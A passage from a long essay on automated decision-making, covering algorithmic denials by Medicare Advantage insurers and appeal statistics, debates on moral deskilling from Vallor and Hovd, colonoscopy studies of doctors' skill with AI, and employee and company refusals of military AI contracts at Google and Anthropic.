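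The investigators could not establish how much of the increase the software caused. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that staff should review. Reviews became faster and denials increased. The company's staff attributed the additional denials to evidence against the requests that earlier reviewers had missed, which may be true. But the sorting may also have made reviewers more suspicious of the requests they saw. UnitedHealthcare could have tested this by asking other doctors to reassess a sample of the denials without knowing which had involved the model.

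Humana's record suggests that an insurer can increase denials without much help from software. In late 2021, a senior medical director there gave training sessions on long-term acute care hospitals, which treat people with several serious conditions and are the most expensive kind of care after a hospital stay. The training stressed the hospitals' high cost and urged reviewers to ask the doctors who recommended them "surprise questions". Humana's denial rate for these hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, though part of that rise may have come from the end of its looser pandemic rules. The investigators did not determine how much Humana was using automation for denials.

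Some of Humana's reviewers did object when the company suggested hospice (care for people who are dying) as an alternative to these hospitals. Medicare Advantage does not cover hospice. After the complaints, the medical directors removed the suggestion from the letters, though it stayed in some training material. Professional values changed what Humana wrote to patients but did not stop the denial rate from rising.

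### What appeals can prove

In 2023 Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests, or 6.4% of the total, according to the American Hospital Association's summary (2025) of an analysis by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, or about 374,000. The insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those, or about 306,000, which is roughly a tenth of all denials.

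Nobody appealed the other 2.8 million denials. The share of all denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 9.6%, if all of those were right, to 98%, if all of them were wrong. Appeals alone can't narrow this range, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Some people don't appeal because they know their case is hopeless, while others have a strong case but are too ill to pursue it.

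A reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer's reviewer judged badly, either. The original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later, as KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) points out. Insurers may also reverse a denial for tactical reasons. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) notes that if an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to the independent reviewer, and losing there damages the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore prefer to reverse those it gets. In all these cases, a patient still waited for care that the insurer eventually agreed to cover.

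The federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) has published figures for particular kinds of care. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. A companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers long-term hospitals and the rehabilitation facilities that treat people after strokes and brain injuries. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

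| | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2023 | 6.4% | 11.7% | 81.7% | 9.6% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Rehabilitation facilities | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term hospitals | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The gap between skilled nursing and rehabilitation is much smaller in the last column than in the appeal success rates (95% and 43%), because rehabilitation patients appeal more often. A 95% success rate is still alarming, since insurers upheld only one in twenty of the denials that patients challenged. NaviHealth handled half of all skilled nursing requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

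Measuring errors properly requires checking a sample of denials whether or not the patients appealed. The inspector general did this in an earlier audit, published in 2022, and found that 13% of the denied requests it sampled from 2019 had met Medicare's rules. That year, patients appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than four fifths of those appeals, so insurers reversed at least 6% of all denials. Even if every reversal corrected a real error, appeals would have caught only about half of the errors. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures may not cover the same insurers.

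The complaint against UnitedHealth nevertheless alleges that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", a figure that has spread widely. The figure is based on the claim that more than 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or by administrative judges. The complaint makes that claim "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party thinks is true but has not yet proved. UnitedHealth says the claim seems to describe the whole market, not its own plans.

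Even if the reversal figure is exactly right, it isn't an error rate, because it covers only the denials that patients appealed. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong. If 36 of the wrongly denied patients appeal and win, and four of the rightly denied patients appeal and lose, 90% of appeals succeed although only 10% of the denials were wrong. The figure also excludes forecasts that didn't lead to a denial. An error rate for nH Predict would have to compare its forecasts with how long patients actually needed care.

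The complaint's other well-known figure, that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, comes from a KFF study of a different market, Affordable Care Act plans. In Medicare Advantage, 11.7% of denials were appealed in 2023. The complaint would have been almost as damning with accurate figures, since nearly nine in ten denials still went unchallenged.

Insurers can also improve their appeal figures without making better decisions. In December 2022, a group of UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal. They said they wanted to make the correct decision earlier. But if an insurer took more care only with those cases, its reversal rate would fall even though its decisions in other cases were no better than before.

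### One denial a second

Cigna's PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, is a much simpler system than nH Predict. It checks whether Cigna will pay for the test or treatment on a claim given the patient's diagnosis, and sends mismatches to a company doctor to deny. According to the lawsuit against Cigna, as HEALTH CARE un-covered summarises it, doctors denied these claims in batches, at about one a second.

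Cigna has said that it uses PxDx only for common, inexpensive procedures that patients have already had, so nobody goes without care. A mistake is therefore less dangerous than ending a stay too early, though the patient may still get a bill. A simple rule may also be right nearly all the time. But if a clinic enters the code for tiredness when the patient has a bone disease that justifies the test, a doctor would have to open the file to see the mistake. She cannot do that while signing 3,600 denials an hour, so her signature does not make the rule more accurate. It may even make the mistake harder to catch, because a patient who believes that a doctor has considered the case is less likely to suspect a typing error.

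No court has yet decided whether software replaced clinical judgement at either company. The judge in the UnitedHealth case has dismissed five of the seven counts and parts of the other two. In February 2025 he let the plaintiffs pursue claims that UnitedHealth broke its contractual promises about how it would make coverage decisions. The case is therefore partly about the right to a human decision, since a company could break such a promise even if its software was accurate.

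In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to "supplant physician decision-making", according to National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026). But it refused to order documents on naviHealth employees' incentives to use the software, which might have shown how free those employees were to depart from it. When UnitedHealth filed its answer on 4 September, the court had not certified the case as a class action, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members. The Cigna plaintiffs asked on 30 October to represent a class of three million people, according to Hoff (2026). Humana faces a similar suit over its use of nH Predict.

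### Does a licence help?

Several states have responded by reserving denials for licensed clinicians. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, insurers may use AI in their reviews, but only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona goes further. Since July 2026, it has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage, so these laws mostly protect people with other kinds of insurance.

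A licence offers some protection because it rules out a fully automatic denial, requires years of training, and can be lost for serious misconduct. But patients can't easily complain to a medical board about a doctor whose name they don't know. Glennette Kell, one of the plaintiffs, says that she asked UnitedHealth after each denial which doctor had made the decision, and that the company refused to tell her.

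Insurers also say that physicians already make their final denials, so a law that requires only this would change little. A licensed doctor could comply with it while signing a denial every second and knowing almost nothing about the patients, if software chooses the cases and her employer decides how many she must finish. Arizona's wording is stricter, but to enforce it a regulator would need to know how long each review took and which documents the doctor opened.

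The inspector general's figures also suggest that a reviewer's employer matters more than their professional licence. Among the 19 insurers, denial rates for skilled nursing ranged from 0.4% to 23%, even though all of them must apply Medicare's coverage criteria and their reviewers belong to the same professions. NaviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, other contractors denied 9%, and insurers that reviewed requests themselves denied 11%. Differences between patients, or in how well hospitals fill in their requests, could explain some of this variation, but they would have to be enormous to explain the full range.

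Medicare is now testing AI-assisted prior authorisation itself. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began on 1 January 2026 in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. It covers a few services in traditional Medicare that officials consider vulnerable to fraud or abuse, such as skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. A licensed clinician must make any decision not to pay. But the private companies that carry out the reviews earn a share of the spending they prevent, so the clinician's employer has a financial reason to prefer a denial.

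There are reasonable grounds for the WISeR experiment. KFF reports that an earlier Medicare programme requiring prior authorisation for some non-emergency ambulance journeys saved about $650 million over four years. Traditional Medicare's denials have also been overturned less often on appeal. In 2022, it denied 27.6% of prior authorisation requests, but only 28.7% of appeals succeeded, compared with more than 80% at the private plans. The services were different, so this isn't a fair comparison of reviewers, but it gives officials a baseline for WISeR. They could learn more by auditing a random sample of WISeR's denials.

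### The company's doctor and the patient's own

The treating doctor has similar training and values to the company's doctor but a different employer, and she may have her own biases. A hospital that needs the bed wants the patient to move to a nursing facility soon, and the facility may earn more if he stays there longer. The treating doctor also doesn't pay for the care she recommends. The company's doctor sees far more cases and may know better how long people usually take to recover.

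However, the treating doctor knows more about the individual patient, and some of what she knows never reaches the insurer. In April 2022, naviHealth told the staff who took requests by phone not to guide callers or give them answers to the company's questions. The company may have wanted to stop hospitals from saying whatever would get a request approved. But a hospital nurse who doesn't know that stairs matter to the decision may not mention them, and the company's doctor can't consider them if they aren't in the file.

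Appeals over ending a stay go to outside organisations, whose reviewers don't work for the insurer but also depend mainly on records. Their decisions help to separate the effect of who employs the reviewers from the effect of the information they have. Several of the plaintiffs lost these appeals. According to the complaint, Carol Clemens could not walk unaided or eat solid food when UnitedHealth told her it would stop paying. An outside organisation rejected her appeal about a day after she learned of the decision. She went home on 3 January 2024, fell three days later, and was in hospital with a severe brain bleed by 9 January.

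These stays may no longer have met Medicare's rules, or outside reviewers in a hurry may have made the same mistake from the same papers. A handful of cases that lawyers selected can't show which is more common, but they do show that independent reviewers aren't always well informed.

A successful appeal may not protect a patient for long. Kell won hers on 27 September 2023, but the complaint says UnitedHealth had sent her a new denial the day before. She lost her next appeal on 10 October, while a metal frame still held her leg immobile. UnitedHealth also refused to pay for a rehabilitation hospital for another plaintiff, Frank Perry, after one of his falls. His wife, a physician, phoned to dispute the decision, and the company eventually agreed to pay. About ten days into his stay, it issued another denial.

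## Does relying on machines wear away the judgement meant to check them?

Laws that reserve denials of care for licensed doctors assume that those doctors can tell when a denial is wrong. Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine went further in February 2026, with a resolution that leaves the final decision to the doctor and forbids punishing anyone who rejects an algorithm's advice. But *A mão que sabia ver e desaprendeu* (GZH, 2026) argues that a right to disagree doesn't give a doctor the competence to do it. That competence comes from practice, much of which software takes over. After five years of confirming discharge dates, the insurer's physician might still know her duties to patients but no longer think to ask about the stairs.

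### Vallor's argument about practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks armed forces face the same danger. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), she warned of moral deskilling, the loss of the ability to make ethical judgements through lack of practice. Like Aristotle, she holds that people acquire virtues by practising them. A child becomes honest by telling the truth, at first with guidance, and eventually learns whom to tell, when and how. Soldiers similarly learn how much force a situation warrants by making such judgements, living with the results and being corrected by people with better judgement. If machines make the judgements, soldiers lose these chances to learn.

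Vallor distinguishes moral skill from virtue. Skill is knowing what to do, while a virtuous person also does it reliably and for the right reasons. A soldier without the skill will fail even if he wants to do right. A profession could therefore keep its code but lose the ability to apply it. Its members would still believe that attacks must be proportionate, but they would no longer be good at recognising one that wasn't.

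She thinks military virtues such as courage, honour and compassion work as a kind of contract between soldiers and society, which separates soldiers from criminals and mercenaries. These virtues restrain soldiers from harming civilians, help them live with what they have done, and let civilians welcome them home. As an example, she contrasts American veterans of the Second World War, who came home to parades, with veterans of Vietnam, who often met indifference or hostility. But the difference in the two wars' popularity probably explains much of that contrast.

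Vallor's argument is most relevant to human review in the case of the supervisor "on the loop", who watches an automated system and can veto what it does. She imagines software that detects cyberattacks and proposes counterattacks, with an officer approving each one. To deserve the authority to overrule the software, the officer needs experience of making such decisions, but the software has always made them. The first supervisors may be fine, because they learned the work before the software arrived, but the officers who replace them when they retire will not have had that chance.

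Vallor thinks moral skill is valuable in itself, so losing it would matter even if machines decided better than soldiers do. She accepts that fewer civilian deaths would count heavily in a machine's favour. But people would regret losing the ability to make beautiful things by hand even if factories made equally good ones, and she thinks losing moral skills would be far worse. Her practical point, that armed forces that promise human supervision need people who are able to supervise, doesn't depend on that comparison.

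Vallor calls whether automation has this effect an empirical question that depends on how people use a technology. She notes that computers freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. Armies can also deskill people without computers, by giving them legal templates and decision trees to follow. She suggests that AI could build moral skill if it pointed out morally important features of a battlefield, or showed soldiers how well their habits matched their own standards of restraint. In a later paper, *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), she described such possibilities as "underrealized" and doubted that market and cultural forces would bring them about.

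### Hovd's reply

Sigurd Hovd, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, agrees that moral deskilling could happen but thinks Vallor is wrong about where it would occur. In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) quotes her later paper, where she writes that soldiers can't acquire military virtues in a classroom or a simulator, "only in the actual practical context of war". He takes this to mean that military virtue is a separate form of moral thinking that has nothing in common with ordinary courage or honesty.

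Hovd rejects the idea that only war teaches people to judge soldiers' conduct. If that were true, civilians would not be qualified to oversee the armed forces, and a legislature would be as unqualified as Vallor's supervisor. Hovd also finds the idea psychologically implausible, because most soldiers see too little combat to form a habit from it. Any military virtue they have must build on the character they already had when they joined.

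Hovd illustrates this with one of Vallor's own examples. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people around the Vietnamese village of My Lai. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between fleeing villagers and the advancing troops to stop the killing. Hovd points to Thompson's upbringing in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism in the American South, and to his time in the scouts and the Episcopal Church. One man's biography can't show which of these things mattered, since many other scouts would not have intervened. But the soldiers who did the killing were also in the practical context of war, so that context is clearly not enough to teach moral skill.

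Hovd also retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. In 2004, a girl of five or six approached Scharre's sniper team near the Afghan border, herding goats as cover while she spotted for Taliban fighters. The laws of war technically allowed the team to shoot her. When they discussed the mission afterwards, nobody mentioned shooting her as an option, and a person hardly needs combat experience to understand why.

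These objections defeat the claim that only war can teach military virtue, but Vallor's argument doesn't depend on such a strong claim. In her 2013 paper, Vallor says that courage and compassion require very different things in battle and in civilian life, which could be true even if they are the same virtues in both. A kind person who has never looked after a baby may want to comfort a crying one but not know how. Hovd partly allows for this, since he accepts that decent people entering a new situation may have to learn practical skills and come to understand what is going on. So he and Vallor disagree about how much practice such people need.

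Hovd's own account starts from the fact that skills depend on their surroundings. A decent trumpeter plays worse in thin mountain air. When the NBA widened the lane in front of the basket, its tallest stars lost some of their advantage, although they were as good as before. In the same way, an army's rules, roles and equipment partly determine what an officer can do well. A new technology can therefore deskill officers by changing the institution they work in, even if their characters stay the same.

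Hovd worries most about the change in scale. Drones made air attacks cheaper and put no pilot at risk, so the United States could carry out many more of them. The Obama administration's lawyers argued that killing enemy leaders from the air was nothing new. Hovd replies that looking at the technology one strike at a time leaves out what it is like to live under armed drones for years.

Suppose every strike in a valley kills one civilian on average, and an officer reasonably judges each one proportionate. At one strike a month, twelve civilians die in a year. At three a day, almost 1,100 die, and people become afraid to go to market or hold a wedding. The officers judge each strike as well as before, but it may be nobody's job to ask whether the whole campaign is still justified. Hovd therefore thinks loss of judgement is more likely among military leaders, who answer for the whole campaign,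 than among operators.

Hovd is also relaxed about moral knowledge passing from people into procedures and software, provided the institution as a whole keeps it. This is more reassuring when the institution serves the public than when it profits from wrong decisions. The sociologist Harry Braverman, whose work gave rise to the idea of deskilling, described how managers took control of production from craftsmen. Hovd sets this aside because armies and hospitals exist for the common good. But when an insurer turns its physicians' knowledge into software, its managers gain control over how the company uses that knowledge, which looks more like what Braverman described.

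### What would tell the two views apart?

If Vallor is right, people who have spent years supervising machines should judge individual cases worse than colleagues who kept deciding for themselves, even with plenty of time, a complete file and no machine. If Hovd is right, they should judge individual cases about as well, but their organisation should miss harms that nobody's job covers.

An insurer could test this by randomly assigning half of its physicians to use the software for two years while the rest work without it, then giving them all the same fifty files with no time limit. Some files would contain a fact that should change the decision, such as that a patient's wife can no longer lift him out of bed. On Vallor's view, the physicians who had used the software would notice fewer of these facts. Equal scores would count against her view, but they wouldn't prove Hovd right. To test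 his view, the insurer would have to change the institution rather than the physicians, for example by showing some offices how many of their patients had returned to hospital, and see whether decisions improved.

The strike on the school in Minab fits Hovd's account better. The analyst's notes never reached the planners' database, and the cuts to civilian-harm teams removed an institutional ability without changing the character of the people who remained. However, AI didn't create the old problem of disconnected databases, and some of the people who approved the target may also have lost practice.

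### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

The best evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The clinics used it on some days and not on others, so researchers could see how doctors performed without it once they were used to it.

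In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) report that doctors performed worse in colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 such examinations in the three months or so before its introduction and 22.4% of 648 in a similar period afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

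The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. The fall was also largest at the clinics that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

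The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same before and after the AI was introduced (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths. Even on days with the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, below the original 28.4%, although earlier trials found that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else was lowering detection on all days.

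A Norwegian trial with a better design for measuring lasting effects found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study, so the two results don't come from opposing research groups. The Norwegian figures count examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, while the Polish ones count adenomas of any size.

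| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegians found more polyps with AI. Their rate also looks higher afterwards than before, but mainly because the three who had found the fewest polyps did few examinations in the last stage. The difference almost disappears once the researchers allow for which doctor did each examination. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed at any stage. Because the AI didn't help them, they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

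Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), makes this less convincing. It covered 4,712 examinations over three years at a centre with AI in half of its rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve. But three years of ordinary practice could have improved the doctors' skills enough to hide a loss caused by AI.

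Nobody knows whether the Polish doctors had lost an ability or were trying less hard. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, said the team couldn't tell whether the doctors saw less or carried out the examination differently, according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected help from AI, which sounds more like reduced effort. Asking the doctors to take special care on a day without AI might have shown the difference, because an immediate recovery in detection would have meant they still had the ability.

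So the Polish result is a reason to keep measuring how doctors perform without AI, but it is weak evidence that AI makes doctors worse. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. That figure doesn't show how many had actually lost skills.

### From missed growths to moral judgement

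Even a proven loss of technical skill would be only indirect evidence of moral deskilling. Finding an adenoma is a visual task, and a laboratory can confirm whether the doctor was right. Judging whether to send a frail man home involves noticing what matters to him, deciding how much risk is acceptable and being willing to argue with a supervisor. A doctor could get worse at finding adenomas without getting worse at making that kind of judgement.

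Moral skill and visual skill may also fade at different rates. A doctor practises finding adenomas only during colonoscopies, but she practises honesty and compassion with patients, colleagues and her own children. If Hovd is right that professional virtues grow out of ordinary ones, moral skill should survive automation better. But the two may fade together if moral skill needs practice in its own setting, as Vallor argues. The colonoscopy studies can't settle this because they measured only what doctors found.

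Losing technical skill can still weaken moral judgement. A physician who can no longer tell from a walking test that a man is likely to fall won't see anything to object to, however much she cares about him. The Polish result would also be closer to moral deskilling if reduced effort explains it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that using AI leaves doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, and responsibility is a professional value. But they didn't measure any of these.

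Some lost skills don't matter. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they don't need to, because they can deal with many complications without open surgery. Rosenbluth reports in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that the gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad thinks AI is different, because it can get worse as the world changes around it and so needs people to supervise it over the long term. An organisation that relies on a doctor to catch the software's mistakes therefore needs that doctor to keep the skill of catching them.

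### Learning without the routine cases

The studies of experienced doctors provide little evidence about people who start their careers with AI, who may have no skill to lose. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* warns that early-career doctors who over-rely on AI may never acquire skills that come from hands-on experience. According to *Ontological deskilling*, trainees who delegate tasks miss chances for repetition, correction and consolidation.

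Routine cases provide most of that repetition. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, AI cut the work of reading mammograms by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. That is very good for patients, but a trainee who would once have read 1,000 mammograms might now read 560. Most of the mammograms she no longer reads would be normal, and she learns to recognise abnormal ones by reading normal ones.

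Moral judgement probably depends on routine cases too. A young doctor who sends fifty patients home and hears what happened to them learns that some people say they can manage because they don't want to be a nuisance. If software handles the easy discharges, she sees only the disputed ones, often through a file, and may never learn how people behave in routine cases.

So far, the evidence on learning with AI is mixed. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment with programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Centrum.cz reports that those who passively accepted AI-generated code scored 17 percentage points lower on a test of understanding than those who worked without AI, while those who asked the AI for explanations did better. In medicine, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues,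 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures for colonoscopy. That study followed only six doctors, but together with the less experienced Norwegians, who improved with AI and showed no clear loss afterwards, it suggests that AI can help beginners without making them dependent on it. A program that marks a growth on the screen shows a beginner where to look, much as a teacher would, whereas one that gives the insurer's physician only a date teaches her very little.

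Employers may notice a training problem too late. Suppose an insurer has twenty reviewers who learned their judgement on hospital wards, and two retire each year. If the insurer gives the routine cases to software, it saves money immediately, and its reviews may look as good as ever for several years. After ten years, all twenty have retired, and their successors have learned mostly from the software they are supposed to check.

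### Exercising commanders' judgement with AI

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), two instructors at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, want officers to use AI in a way that develops their judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, they support using AI in war and accept that it can improve decisions. But they worry that an officer who keeps accepting its recommendations without thinking is practising deference, even if every recommendation is right. They are equally critical of an officer who routinely ignores a useful tool, because that shows a lack of prudence.

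One proposal is that AI should inform commanders' deliberation, as a trusted staff officer would, and help them develop practical wisdom. Under this proposal, training with AI would also teach officers not to over-rely on it, and they would practise planning operations with and without it. One reason is that commanders may lose access to AI during a war. Another is that AI magnifies the effects of its user's ability, good or poor, so a poor commander with powerful software could do more damage than one without it.

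This is a sensible proposal, but Ringquist and Thompson offer no data on whether it works and say little about how planning exercises would train moral judgement. Drawing up a plan without AI maintains an officer's planning skills, but she could do it well without ever thinking about the people living near the target.

A more demanding exercise could have an officer decide whether to strike a truck full of rockets beside an apartment block and write down her reasons. AI could then show her what she had overlooked, such as a clinic that opens next door at noon, and she would have to defend or change her decision in front of other officers. Software could produce hundreds of different cases with little effort, which would give officers some of the practice that automation takes away.

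Vallor doubts that simulations have the detail or the moral weight to produce real virtue. Pilots keep up their skills in simulators, where a crash is an obvious failure, but officers can reasonably disagree about how many deaths are justified to destroy a truckload of rockets. If AI graded the officers' answers, they might only learn to agree with it, so experienced people would have to lead a discussion of the answers.

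Practice for individual commanders would also miss the kind of failure that worries Hovd. Instructors could test for it by running the exercise with a whole headquarters and putting a note in a separate database saying that one of the targets had become a school. They could then see whether anyone found the note and whether it reached the commander before she approved the list.

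## Can professionals refuse, and who answers for the decision if they do not?

An officer or doctor with well-practised judgement may still have to refuse to take part in a decision. The employer at least formally allows her to override a recommendation, but if she refuses to take part, she disobeys her employer or commander and may lose her job or go to prison.

### What a refusal requires

Suppose the insurer tells its physician to approve all forty recommendations by noon. She has grounds to refuse only if she knows that something is wrong, and she won't know about the man on the third floor unless she has read his file. She also needs legal protection. Brazil's medical council forbids anyone to punish doctors for rejecting an algorithm's advice, but an employer can find another reason not to renew a contract. A physician with savings and a nearby hospital that needs staff can therefore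 risk refusing more easily than one whose visa depends on her job.

It also helps if her colleagues refuse with her, because the insurer can't easily replace them all and they may know things she doesn't. One fall after an early discharge looks like bad luck, but if six physicians compare notes and find nine such falls in a month, they have a reason to stop signing early discharges.

### The soldier's duty to disobey

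Military law punishes disobedience but sometimes requires it. American courts-martial presume that an order is lawful, so a soldier who disobeys one takes a serious risk. But a soldier who obeys cannot use the order as a defence if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known it was unlawful. A court-martial applied that test when it convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering villagers at My Lai, although he said he had been following orders. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, similarly allows this defence for war crimes only if the soldier had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not "manifestly unlawful".

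An order to shoot captured villagers is manifestly unlawful because anyone who receives it can see that it is wrong, but a mistaken recommendation usually leads to an order that looks lawful. If planners tell a missile crew to hit a Revolutionary Guard building at certain coordinates, the crew can't tell from the order that the building is now a school, as it was in Minab. The personnel who prepared to board the Chinese ship had no obvious reason to refuse either, since intercepting parts for nuclear weapons is a plausible military task. Engadget reports that CNN could not find out, even afterwards, what the ship was really carrying.

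Asking soldiers to refuse more readily would not help much. Suppose one target in 100 is a mistake and looks no different from the others. A crew that refused every order it could not personally confirm would refuse 99 lawful orders to stop one wrong strike, and no armed force could work that way. The duty to disobey therefore protects people against atrocities much better than against errors. Someone who suspects an error can ask for another check without disobeying, but this helps only if somebody has time to do it.

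### Google's employees and Project Maven

People who build the software can refuse long before anyone chooses a target. In September 2017, Google signed a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage for Project Maven. Fortune (2018) describes the deal as part of an effort by Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, to win government work in a market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated.

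About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end Google's involvement. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) quotes their view that Google "should not be in the business of war". The Software Ethics Casebook reproduces a passage in which they also argued that the company could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technologies to third parties. About a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June 2018, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended the following March.

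These employees had most of what a refusal requires, since they knew what the contract was for, could easily find other jobs, and acted together in their thousands. They ended Google's part in Maven but not the programme itself. Clubic's *Google face à une fronde interne sur l’usage militaire de son IA* (2026) reports that Palantir took over the contract, and Maven later became the system that American planners used against Iran. The protest also led Google to adopt principles ruling out AI for weapons and surveillance. Google kept that pledge until February 2025, when Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory DeepMind, cited global competition for leadership in AI as the reason for dropping it.

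In April 2026, employees tried again when more than 600 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai not to let the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models on classified networks. Google can't see what the military asks a model on such a network or what it does with the answers. In a letter quoted in Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026), the employees therefore argued that Google could rule out harmful uses only by refusing all classified work. Google still signed the deal within hours. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026), the contract bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operational decisions.

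The second protest was smaller, and Clubic reports that a third of the signatories asked to stay anonymous for fear of reprisals. Fortune (2026) cites the view that such protests have become harder to organise because automation is reducing staff numbers across the industry. Google had also spent years rebuilding its military business, so it had more to lose by refusing.

Some of the objectors have since left. Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, describes lobbying senior colleagues against the deal while management insisted that Google would not give in. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had signed the April letter, resigned over the company's current military contracts. A resignation can draw attention to a problem, but it also leaves one fewer person to object from inside the company.

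### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal came from its leaders rather than its staff. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and that in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

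Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave the company's reasons. He wrote that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values even where it was legal. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He had no objection in principle to autonomous weapons, which he thought might prove critical to national defence, but he considered current models too unreliable for them. He said such weapons could not be trusted to exercise the judgement that professional troops show every day.

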